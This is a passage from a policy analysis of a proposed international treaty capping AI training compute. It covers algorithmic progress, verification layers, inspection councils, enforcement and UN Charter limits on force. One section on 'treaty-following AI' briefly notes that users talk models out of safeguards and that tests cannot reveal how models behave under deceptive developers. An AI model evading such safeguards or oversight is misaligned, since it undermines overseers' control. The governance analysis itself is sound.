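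Parties could still disagree about which operations to count. Chips run faster when they use less precise numbers, so the MIRI draft counts either the raw operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, is harder to deal with. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance using 3% of the training compute. A party that counted only the small model's training could greatly understate the compute behind a powerful system. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists other ways around a threshold, including reusing parts of existing models and enlarging a finished one. Negotiators can settle most of these questions in a technical annex before anyone is accused of a violation, but they can't settle the assumptions in a safety case that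 way.

### How better algorithms loosen the cap

A fixed compute cap permits more capable models every year as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, then after three years a run at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 27 times as much compute today. That is 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well into the range of the models that followed GPT-4. To keep the cap equally strict, the parties would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

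The threefold rate was the usual assumption when MIRI wrote its draft. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, collects three separate estimates between roughly three and four. Several newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, published a best guess of tenfold in February 2026 and gave an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. It measures how quickly newer models reduce the compute needed to match an earlier model's score, and finds a weighted average of sixtyfold and a median of sixteenfold.

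| Yearly gain | Loosening after three years | Cap with the same effect as 10²⁴ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8 times | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 3× | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6× | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 10× | 1,000 times | 10²¹ |
| 60× | 216,000 times | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

If the cap had to fall tenfold each year, then within three years it would equal the amount of computation that sixteen H100s perform in about 18 hours. If it had to fall sixtyfold each year, a single H100 could reach it in a little over an hour. A treaty based on counting chips would have stopped working long before the cap fell that low.

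All of these rates are uncertain, because companies often don't disclose their training compute and models soon reach the top scores on the benchmarks that researchers use for comparison. Anson Ho of Epoch AI accepts that a questionable assumption in one of his earlier papers may have inflated its estimate by as much as nine times.

Algorithmic progress might also slow under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gain to two changes, adopting the transformer (the design behind current language models) and balancing model size and training data better. The measured benefit grows with the size of the run, so developers who couldn't build larger models would miss part of it. However, this finding extrapolates from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the recent improvement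 came from better data, which developers could keep collecting under a cap.

MIRI's draft tries to stop algorithms from improving by restricting research into more efficient training and allowing runs that need approval to use only techniques on an agreed list. If that worked, a fixed compute cap would keep limiting AI capabilities to the same level. But the parties can't inspect every idea, and gains can be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of normal progress. A secret discovery of that size would allow more capable models to be trained under the cap before the other parties knew to lower it.

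MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after publication. By then, a threefold yearly gain would already have made the cap three to nine times looser.

### Running models for longer

A cap on training compute doesn't count the compute used for inference, which means running a finished model. Since late 2024, developers have increasingly sold reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and tend to do better the longer they run.

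Inference compute can partly substitute for training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting the compute needed to run a model tenfold, at the same level of ability, takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. If the trade-off also works in reverse, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP of training could use ten times more compute to run its model and match one trained with 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. That would close much or all of the gap between MIRI's cap and the largest known training runs, although the trade-off is unlikely to hold for every task.

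The effect is large in recent models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that reasoning models brought as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. It also reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model. A treaty that judged the two by training compute would have treated GPT-4.5 as more dangerous. There is no reliable figure for how much of a current model's ability comes from running it longer. Epoch AI says that companies also publish too little about the later stages of training to measure how much those stages contribute.

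*Beyond Training* finds that existing compute thresholds do not count inference. MIRI's limit of sixteen H100-equivalent chips outside monitored sites partly addresses this, because very heavy inference needs many chips and, as Barnett observes, may be feasible only in large clusters that inspectors would be watching anyway. But under MIRI's plan, inspectors would allow existing models to run freely, on the assumption that none of them is dangerous. If one proved dangerous when run for long enough, the parties would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. That could mean monitoring clusters of a few chips, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

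### Who may change the limit

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons underground. A 150-kiloton explosion is as destructive now as it was then, so nobody has had to revise the number. A compute cap needs regular revision, and amending a treaty is a poor way to do it. States have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model because it has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments to its main obligations.

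*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early draft of a compute treaty, provided for regular revision. It proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulation above 10²¹, and a separate ban on human-level AI and superintelligence. The parties would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban threshold, until they could set up an agency to adjust both thresholds. States never took up the proposal, but MIRI chose the same 10²⁴ threshold two years later. If algorithms had become three times more efficient each year, that threshold would by then have been nine times looser than in 2023.

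Even yearly meetings may be too infrequent. In a year, the cap would become three times looser at the older estimate of progress and ten times looser at Epoch AI's. Scholefield and colleagues, who leave revision to the safety institutes, cite advice from Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. The cap would then loosen between revisions by about 20% at the threefold rate and 50% at the tenfold rate. Officials would also have to use their power to revise the cap. The European Union's AI Act lets officials revise its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which developers have extra duties, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes that threshold as static while the compute used in frontier training runs doubles about every six months.

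The MIRI draft lets the director-general of the technical body act alone if waiting would create a security risk. The director-general can immediately change the training thresholds, the permitted number of unmonitored chips or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China can end the change by withholding its approval.

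Suppose that tests on approved models show that training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP have become dangerous, and the director-general lowers the cap to 10²³. If one of the two governments objects, the old cap returns on the thirty-first day. A laboratory with 1,000 H100s at a monitored site could wait until then and, if inspectors approved, complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in twelve days. The other government would have a last chance to stop the run through the approval requirement, but the lower cap, which both governments had treated as urgent, would no longer apply.

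A drafter could reverse the default, so that a tighter limit stays in force until the council agrees to loosen it. This would help when the danger grows while governments argue. But it would also let one mistaken official hold back AI in both countries for as long as either government found the restriction useful. Scher and colleagues defend council review partly as protection against misguided restrictions by overzealous officials. A compromise might keep an emergency limit in force for six months, long enough for both governments to repeat the tests.

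Slower procedures apply to the rest of the MIRI draft. The technical body can make routine changes to definitions, subject to a veto by either council member. Changing an article's purpose or the treaty's institutions requires an amendment, which takes effect once the council agrees, without a vote by the other parties. The review conference meets only every three years, and in that time an unchanged cap would become 27 times looser at the threefold annual rate.

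However quickly officials can lower the cap, doing so is useful only if inspectors can still find the chips. Scher and colleagues think that finding a site with 10,000 advanced chips is relatively easy, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Their own limit of sixteen is already in that last range, and they say it may have to fall to eight.

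## Choosing who inspects and who decides

Inspectors who have found the chips still need to know what the chips are computing. They must also look for research that the treaty bans, because better algorithms would let a smaller cluster train an equally dangerous model. Each task requires a different kind of access. Inspectors must enter buildings to count chips, but learning what the chips compute requires some view of code and models that companies and governments guard closely. Inspectors have to learn about research mostly by talking to people.

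### What inspectors can find out

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides chip verification into four checks. Each state first declares its large computing clusters and what it runs on them. Inspectors then check that the declared work took place as described, that the treaty allows it, that the declared clusters did nothing else, and that the state has no undeclared clusters. A government that wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest check, so if three of the checks would each catch 90% of violations and the other only 30%, the chance of detection is effectively 30%. That is just below the 32% needed to deter cheating in Gan's worked example.

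Baker and colleagues also describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle perform all four checks alone. The table's readiness estimates come partly from an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which assumes that the cheater is a state willing to spend billions of dollars.

| Layer | What it gives the parties | Access it needs | Readiness |
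|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A signed record of the models, data and code that each chip used | Disclosure of chip designs, and perhaps new chips | Two to five years away, as of late 2025 |
| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | Devices in each data centre that both sides have vetted | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
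| Power and other sensors | An estimate of total chip activity, to compare with the declared total | Sensors in each data centre, and a separate cluster that both sides trust | Technical problems unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff about any kind of violation | Regular, confidential contact with staff | Under a year |
| Interviews | Answers from staff that inspectors can compare | Permission to question staff | Under a year |
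| National intelligence | Evidence of any kind of violation, including at undeclared sites | No permission from the inspected state | In use already, reliability unclear |

The estimate for chips comes from Scher and colleagues, who adopted a 2024 forecast of two to five years and saw no significant progress in the following year. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend on people and ordinary visits to data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes such visits as possible now, but they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also quotes Miles Brundage and others, who judge the most demanding kind of audit "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That audit would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception.

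Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because they find that giving inspectors access can often substitute for technology. A government that lets foreign inspectors count its chips and install cameras doesn't have to wait for tamper-proof hardware. They expect it would take states less than a year to set up a registry of chips and verify it by counting. New chips are easier to track than old ones, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced types.

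One of their methods could also let inspectors learn what chips are doing without reading any code. Chips exchange far more data when many of them train a model together than when they answer users' questions. Inspectors could allow fast connections only within groups of, say, 128 chips, so that the groups could run existing models but could not efficiently train a large one together. Inspectors would need to examine the network equipment and keep cameras on it. The restriction might also hamper permitted work with images and video, and a new training method could make it ineffective.

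Whistleblowers, interviews and spies, the layers that depend on staff, work best against large projects. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and anyone on a secret project of that size might report it. If each layer independently had an even chance of exposing a violation, only one violation in eight would escape all three. But their failures would probably be related, because a government that frightens its scientists into silence, or a laboratory that replaces them with AI, weakens all three layers at once.

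Research is harder to check than computing, since a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to frontier development. Under their draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. These officials would need to know which research is forbidden. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which studies how governments could check compliance with such a ban, deliberately leaves that question open. The MIRI draft assigns the decision to a division of the treaty's technical body, with a representative from every party.

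Verification also depends on the size of the forbidden project. The layers in the RAND paper are meant for work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for 60 days would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the cap in MIRI's draft. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that earlier studies do not establish how little compute a violation can require before verification stops being feasible. A treaty that sets a very low cap to be safe may therefore leave its inspectors with methods designed for much larger projects.

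### Four possible inspectors

States could rely only on their own intelligence agencies to check compliance. This requires no new organisation and gives no foreigner the right to enter a laboratory. A treaty can still help by protecting this monitoring. In the 1972 treaty on missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other "national technical means", and the MIRI draft adopts that promise.

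An intelligence agency that finds evidence of a violation may refuse to publish it if doing so would expose its sources. Other governments must then take the agency's word, and the accused state has nothing specific to answer. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could trust the United States to expose Chinese violations, and China to expose American ones, because each has an interest in doing so. This is reasonable as long as the two remain rivals, but it would fail if they quietly agreed to overlook each other's projects.

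Two powers that inspect each other get better evidence, and each collects it with its own people. START, a 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, took effect in 1994, and the United States and Russia carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors from each side could watch the gates of certain former missile plants for thirteen years but could not go inside. Two governments could begin such inspections sooner than they could build an international agency.

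Mutual inspection puts secrets at the greatest risk, because the inspectors work for the state that would gain most from stealing them. A missile inspector could often do the job by measuring a vehicle at the gate, but an AI inspector may need to know what is happening inside the chips. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices, and it allows more automated checks and less access for foreigners at sensitive sites. Such exceptions make the treaty easier for a military to accept, but they reduce inspection at some of the sites where a rival would most fear a secret project.

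A network of national AI safety institutes with power to pause projects, as in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, would expose the fewest secrets, since each institute could examine its own country's models at home. A well-staffed institute with legal powers could act within days. However, each government would have to trust a rival's findings just when that rival had most to gain from continuing its projects.

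The existing network, which governments founded in Seoul in May 2024 to coordinate the testing of models, gives little reason for optimism. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the United States has since withdrawn from joint testing and describes the network's coordinating role as increasingly nominal. It also reports that the British institute's mandate changed twice in 15 months, moving from broad AI safety towards national security. The institutes do share some tools, such as the British institute's public testing software, but letting foreign colleagues halt a national project would be much harder.

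An international inspectorate would have no laboratory to favour, so states may trust it more readily than they would trust inspectors from a rival state. The usual model is the IAEA, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. It uses over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has moved equipment or material. It also counts declared nuclear material, studies satellite images and takes environmental samples. AI inspectors could use cameras, seals and counting in the same way, but they would have no good equivalent of environmental sampling, because AI chips leave no radioactive traces and are hard to distinguish from other computers at a distance.

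The main drawback of an inspectorate is delay. Baker and colleagues expect a third-party body to take longer to set up than national teams, and it would lack the intelligence services of a major power. The IAEA has no such services either, and has often learned of violations from its members, whose intelligence helped to reveal undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a multilateral body that would use devices on the chips for routine checks and send auditors only when someone disputes the result. This would protect secrets and save labour, but the devices are not ready.

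The IAEA's experience suggests using both national agencies and international inspectors. National agencies are better at noticing problems, while an international team can examine the site and report what it finds without exposing the original source. Until such a team exists, the two leading powers could inspect each other with some outside help. Baker and colleagues mention a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries as interviewers. An engineer might speak more freely to a Swiss interviewer than to an American or Chinese official, and the interviewer would have less reason to steal the company's secrets.

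### Regulators that answer to politicians

Any of these arrangements needs national officials to count chips, license projects and let inspectors in. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI for a 20-year halt on the most powerful models, would give this work to regulators who are adequately independent of politics. These regulators could stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies.

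Critics object that such regulators do not fit China's political system. Chinese regulators work under the Communist Party, and central ministries, local governments and favoured companies can press them to ignore violations. China already tends to enforce AI rules in campaigns that follow the Party's priorities. A regulator might apply the treaty faithfully at first, then make a series of small concessions to a well-connected laboratory.

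Local governments are a further difficulty because they do much of the daily enforcement and their leaders win promotion partly through economic growth. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and delayed enforcement to protect local industry. This changed when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province with a leading AI laboratory would have similar reasons to protect it.

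The critics would therefore require competence, transparency and outside verification instead of independence. They point to China's civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside two Chinese agencies that are both part of Party-led ministries. For AI, an international body could supply local authorities with equipment, training and standard procedures, and observe how they work in the process. Central inspection teams could bypass the provinces. The Party committees inside companies might also help, but the critics are unsure because more central control would make compliance depend even more on what the central government wants.

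These changes would help if Beijing wanted to comply with the treaty and a province did not. They would not restrain Beijing itself, and a competent, obedient regulator could make it easier for the state to organise a violation. Only inspectors from outside the country can address that danger. The United States and Britain need outside inspectors too, because their elected governments have changed what their own institutes do without breaking any law. A treaty that depends on regulators being independent is fragile wherever a government can redirect them, most clearly in China.

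### What happens if the council does nothing

Suppose an intelligence agency reports a hidden cluster and the accused government denies it. A challenge inspection could settle the matter, but someone must have the authority to order one. The table compares four councils, assuming that every member votes.

| Council | Members | If it takes no decision | Votes needed to approve | Votes needed to prevent |
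|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China council in MIRI's technical report | 2 | No inspection | 2 | 1 |
| Council in the version on the book's website | 15 | No inspection | 8 | 8 |
| IAEA board | 35 | No order | 18 | 18 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 41 | Inspection goes ahead | 0 | 31 |

The IAEA carries out routine inspections without a vote. If a state resists, the matter goes to the agency's board, which normally decides by a majority of the members voting. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can start a challenge inspection by requesting one. The Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within twelve hours.

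If two-thirds of the IAEA board sided with the accused state, 23 members would outvote 12 and the board would not order an inspection. If two-thirds of the chemical weapons council did the same, the inspection would still go ahead, because their 27 votes would be four short of the number needed to stop it. In the US–China council, the accused power could block an inspection with its own vote alone.

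Whether an inspection can be blocked depends little on the council's size. Under the chemical weapons rule, three-quarters of all members must vote against an inspection to stop it. If the US–China council adopted that rule, both members would have to vote against, so an inspection could be stopped only if the government that requested it changed its mind. If the 41-member council adopted the consensus rule, any one member could block the inspection of a suspected site. The default also determines what happens when governments abstain. Under the chemical weapons rule, stopping an inspection on the 41-member council takes 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if eleven members abstain.

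Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default, so that an inspection needs the council's agreement. Once the council agrees, the accused state must grant access within 24 hours, and officials may watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. But the council has no deadline for deciding, so a government could ask for more information for weeks before the 24 hours began. In Gan's model, even a two-month delay made a pause much harder to sustain.

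They require consensus because they expect great powers to join only if the treaty suits their own security, and because they want few enough decision-makers to allow quick changes. If one power blocks an inspection, the other can still rely on its own intelligence services, which receive everything the technical body learns. The two governments may not agree to anything stronger, but this arrangement leaves the most serious accusations to national intelligence, the source other states find hardest to check.

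A veto over inspections makes concealment easier, but a veto over training runs favours caution. Under the same draft, a monitored training run can't start unless both countries' inspectors approve it. The draft also requires consensus to appoint the technical body's head and adopt its budget, so either government could stop the body from working without formally breaking the treaty. Drafters could prevent this with a rule that keeps the previous head and budget in place until the council agrees on new ones.

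The draft would need few changes to adopt the opposite default for inspections. It limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, which protects against harassment. Each power could have a right to those 20 inspections without a vote. New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty on strategic weapons, set a precedent by entitling each side to as many as 18 on-site inspections a year. The draft also requires both the accused state and the accuser to approve the inspectors. They would have to agree on a list in advance, so that a dispute over names couldn't block an inspection the way a veto can.

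The drawback is that each government would have to open as many as 20 sites of its rival's choosing, possibly including military ones, and some governments would refuse to join on those terms. For a treaty meant to prevent a single catastrophe, securing this access is still a better use of political effort than negotiating the number of council seats, because a council of any size is of little use if the suspected government can keep inspectors out.

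Even when the default favours inspection, states may be reluctant to request one. No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The threat of one may have deterred cheating, but governments may also have feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by letting the council consider an inspection based on the technical body's own analysis, so no government has to make the accusation.

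A state can still refuse entry after an inspection is ordered, as North Korea did when the IAEA demanded a special inspection in 1993. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can presume a state is in violation if it refuses to cooperate, as nuclear safeguards do. Otherwise a state could gain more by keeping inspectors out than by letting them find the evidence.

### AI agents that obey the treaty

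*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on the Institute for Law & AI's website, proposes reducing the need for inspectors by changing how AI agents behave. States would build their agents, which are systems that can pursue goals with little supervision, to follow instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. If an official asked such an agent to organise a training run above the treaty's cap, it would refuse. Developers already train models to follow written principles, and they would add the treaty text to those principles.

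This would let a government make a promise about what its agents will do without letting a rival watch every instruction it gives them. It would also make it harder for officials to use agents to look for loopholes. The article suggests that agents could interpret the treaty using the ordinary international rules of interpretation, or special rules backed by a tribunal. It also proposes holding each state legally responsible for its agents' actions, so that a government could not blame a violation on its software.

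The proposal covers only agents that states deploy. Private companies, which develop most leading models, would need separate rules. If a state secretly trained another agent without the restriction, the treaty-following agents would not necessarily detect it. They might help a willing state keep its promise, but they would not find hidden chips.

Reliability is a deeper problem. Scher and Thiergart thought a similar idea was probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of work. For more advanced systems, they thought it might be as hard as the general problem of making AI share human aims, and they gave a range of "1–100? years". Ordinary users already talk models out of their safeguards, and a government that controls an agent has far more ways to change it. A treaty against superintelligence exists largely because developers cannot guarantee that a very capable system will obey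 its instructions, so relying on such a system's obedience to enforce the treaty would be circular.

More modest uses of AI look better. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems doing engineering work could be trained to refuse to take part in violations and to report them, which would replace some of the human whistleblowers lost when their jobs are automated. They also describe AI auditors that could examine a company's secret code, report only whether the company complied, and then have their memories erased. Such auditors could let two governments inspect each other while revealing fewer secrets, provided that both trusted the auditors.

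To have that trust, each government would have to confirm how the other had trained the system and that the version in use was the one it had examined. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could confirm this by repeating parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. They doubt that testing the finished model would be enough, because current tests cannot show how a model will behave when its developer may be trying to deceive the testers. Inspectors would therefore need the agent's code and training records before they could rely on its promise to obey.

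## Enforcing the limit jointly

When inspectors find a forbidden project, or a government refuses to let them look, the other parties have to make the violator stop. They can withdraw benefits, cut off chips and computing services, impose sanctions, sabotage the project by cyberattack and, as a last resort, seize or destroy its hardware. The early steps are fairly safe but slow. The later ones might stop a training run within days but might also start a war.

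### Who orders each step, and what it needs to work

| Step | Minimal design | Agency design |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of benefits | Each state withdraws what it provides | Council suspends the violator's access and votes |
| Denial of chips and services | Each state applies its own export controls | Council finds a violation, and every party must stop supplies |
| Sanctions | Each state acts under its own law | Council orders them, or only calls for them |
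| Cyber operations | Each state decides, usually in secret | Council authorises a member to act |
| Seizure or destruction | Each state decides, within the UN Charter | Council recommends or approves force, within the UN Charter |

Even a powerful council would have to rely on its members for customs officers, hackers and aircraft. The council in MIRI's technical report has less power than the right-hand column suggests. It can require a violator to give up AI hardware, but it can only call for sanctions and recommend force.

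Withdrawing benefits hurts only a state that receives them. In a post about countries that stay outside its draft treaty, the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes giving members access to shared computing clusters for approved uses and helping poorer members with the cost of monitoring. A small country might miss these benefits a great deal. But the United States and China would provide them, so withdrawing them would put hardly any pressure on the states with the most important AI projects.

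Denying a violator chips works because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their smallest circuits. An embargo does not remove the chips a violator already has, so it may not end a project, but it can keep the project small. A violator with 1,000 H100s could reach MIRI's cap in twelve days but would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of the largest known runs.

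Governments can cut off access to services faster than access to hardware. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, as Miotti (2026) recounts in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Anthropic had to disable both models, so the order took effect quickly but also cut off people it was not aimed at. States that lose access may challenge such restrictions as unlawful. In their defence, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law obliges states to cooperate against the threat from AI and so helps to justify limits on its development.

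Sanctions need many participants and a lot of time to work. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran did not accept limits on it until 2015. In Gan's worked example, however, a secret AI project could overtake the leader within a year.

Cyber operations are quicker, but the attacker needs a way into the target's systems, and the damage may not last. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). AI developers track a model's performance during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. A council is also poorly suited to approving such an attack, because debating it could warn the target. Even under an agency design, these operations would probably stay with national intelligence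 services.

Bombing a data centre requires only its location and a weapon that can reach it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes how Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centres. However, bombing a data centre does not destroy copies of a model's weights kept elsewhere. Force is therefore most useful before a dangerous model exists, which is also when the evidence of danger is weakest.

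### Article XII of the MIRI draft

Article XII lets any party act without asking the council first if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to. It may take protective actions that are "necessary and proportionate", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters and military attacks on AI hardware. The target can be a party, a non-party or a private group. Except in emergencies, the acting party must first try other measures, such as trade and financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

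The article also restricts the attacker, which may not annex territory, overthrow a government or pursue wider military aims. It must publish a statement of its purpose, the activities and assets it is targeting, and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, or once the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the hardware. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these rules, and the council reviews each one afterwards.

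Arms-control treaties usually leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues spell them out because they think deterrence holds the agreement together and works better when everyone understands it. That is a good reason, and stating the threats publicly also lets the target know what it must do to end the attack.

The safeguards are weaker than they look, though. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. The draft doesn't require an inspection before an attack, and the attacker judges whether its own evidence is credible. The trigger is also broad, because the draft treats any unauthorised training run over the compute limits as an attempt at superintelligence. A run no larger than DeepSeek-V3's could therefore trigger Article XII. Proportionality should rule out bombing such a project, but the attacker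 would also be the first to judge whether its response was proportionate.

The treaty could require a party to demand an inspection before attacking, and allow force only if the suspect refuses entry or inspectors confirm the violation. If a party could make this demand without a council vote, the draft's 24-hour deadline for access would limit the delay to a day or two. The inspection might prevent an attack on a harmless site, whose damage a later appeal couldn't undo.

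### States outside the treaty

A non-party can harm the treaty even if it never tries to build superintelligence. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that non-parties would attract researchers who want to avoid the ban, sell AI services more cheaply because they bear none of the ban's costs, and host projects that a party wants to hide. Monitoring all non-parties would cost each member the most at the start, when few states had joined.

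To discourage countries from staying outside the treaty, the team proposes that parties refuse to sell non-parties AI chips or chipmaking machines. Parties could also ban imports of non-parties' AI services, and they would monitor their own data centres to stop outsiders from renting chips for forbidden work. A non-party would have trouble replacing its old chips as they wore out or became obsolete.

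Article VIII would bar parties and their citizens from funding, hosting, teaching or equipping banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved to a non-party to continue such research would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for a rogue project to hire. The draft encourages parties to spy on non-parties but doesn't require it.

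If all this fails, Article XII applies to non-parties as it does to members. Miotti, by contrast, lists only export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as examples of how a coalition could respond. Governments would find his version easier to sign, but a determined outsider could also defy it more easily. The MIRI team admits that even with the threat of force, some parties may abandon the treaty and join the race if an outsider rushes to build superintelligence and the parties aren't sure they can stop it.

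### What the UN Charter allows

A treaty among some states can't override the UN Charter, which takes priority over their other agreements. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) sets out the two exceptions: the Security Council may authorise force under Article 42, and states may defend themselves under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". The novelty of AI doesn't create a third exception. As an article on AI in Just Security notes, the International Court of Justice has affirmed that the ban on force covers all weapons, whatever technology they use.

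Article XII of the MIRI draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter and asserts that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in February 2026, partly to keep it from acquiring a nuclear weapon. These attacks are the closest precedent for bombing a data centre because of what it might produce, and most international lawyers who have written about them would reject the draft's reading of Article 51.

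The International Bar Association condemned the 2026 Israel-US strikes on Iran. Its statement, quoted in Scottish Legal News' *IBA condemns Israel-US strikes on Iran as unlawful escalation*, applies a test that dates from the *Caroline* incident of 1837. A state may strike first only if the danger is so immediate and overwhelming that it has no other option and "no moment for deliberation". According to the Law Gazette, this means that an attack must be expected within a few hours or a day. Some states accept a looser test for modern weapons, but they must still show that force is necessary to stop a devastating threat. ELDH (2026), a European lawyers' association, adds that a breach of nuclear obligations, however serious, doesn't entitle other states to use force. By the same reasoning, a breach of an AI treaty wouldn't entitle them to use force.

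Superintelligence is a poor fit for the tests for an imminent attack. Middle East Eye describes two requirements, clear evidence that a state intends to strike and a narrow window in which its victim can still act. An AI project might meet the second, since there could be a final week in which anyone could stop it, but it would usually fail the first. A government about to lose control of its AI does not intend to attack anybody, and one that hopes to dominate its rivals may not have decided to use force.

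Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* contrasts a broad consensus among international lawyers that the 2026 attack was illegal with the mild or even supportive reactions of many states. A coalition that bombed a superintelligence project might therefore face little diplomatic backlash. But every government that excuses such an attack makes it easier for another state to bomb a rival's ordinary data centre and claim that it was preventing superintelligence.

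The rules are looser for less severe measures. Sanctions and export controls do not count as force under the UN Charter. For cyber operations, *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (International Law Blog, 2026) explains that under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a widely cited guide to the law, a key factor in whether an operation counts as force is how directly it causes its consequences. A cyberattack that physically destroyed thousands of chips would probably count as force, while one that quietly spoiled a training run might not.

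States also can't lawfully use force as a penalty. *Internet Attacks*, a 2001 paper on the rules for cyber operations, notes that customary law prohibits force for retaliation or punishment. A state may use only the force necessary to end a threat. For the deterrence condition discussed earlier, this means lawful force can take away what a cheat hoped to gain, but any extra penalty has to come from sanctions.

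Ratifying Article XII strengthens the parties' legal position among themselves, because each state agrees in advance that protective actions against it are not aggression. Lawyers dispute whether this consent still counts if the government objects at the time of the action. Advance consent doesn't cover non-parties or states that have withdrawn, and other countries can't waive those states' protection under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter.

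The Security Council could give much firmer authority. It can act on a threat to the peace before any attack is under way, so it could lawfully order a superintelligence project to close and authorise force if the project continued. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States). A permanent member can use its veto even when its own conduct is in question. The Council could therefore act against a project in a country that no permanent member would use its veto to protect, but not against one in the United States or China.

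The Security Council has found a way around the veto for sanctions. When it lifted its sanctions on Iran in 2015, it provided that they would return thirty days after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless it voted to keep them lifted. A veto could block that vote but not the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned over Russian and Chinese objections. An AI treaty could copy it by having the Council approve sanctions in advance and suspend them for as long as a state complies. The United States and China would have to agree to this while neither was under suspicion. Neither is likely to accept the same procedure for the use of force.

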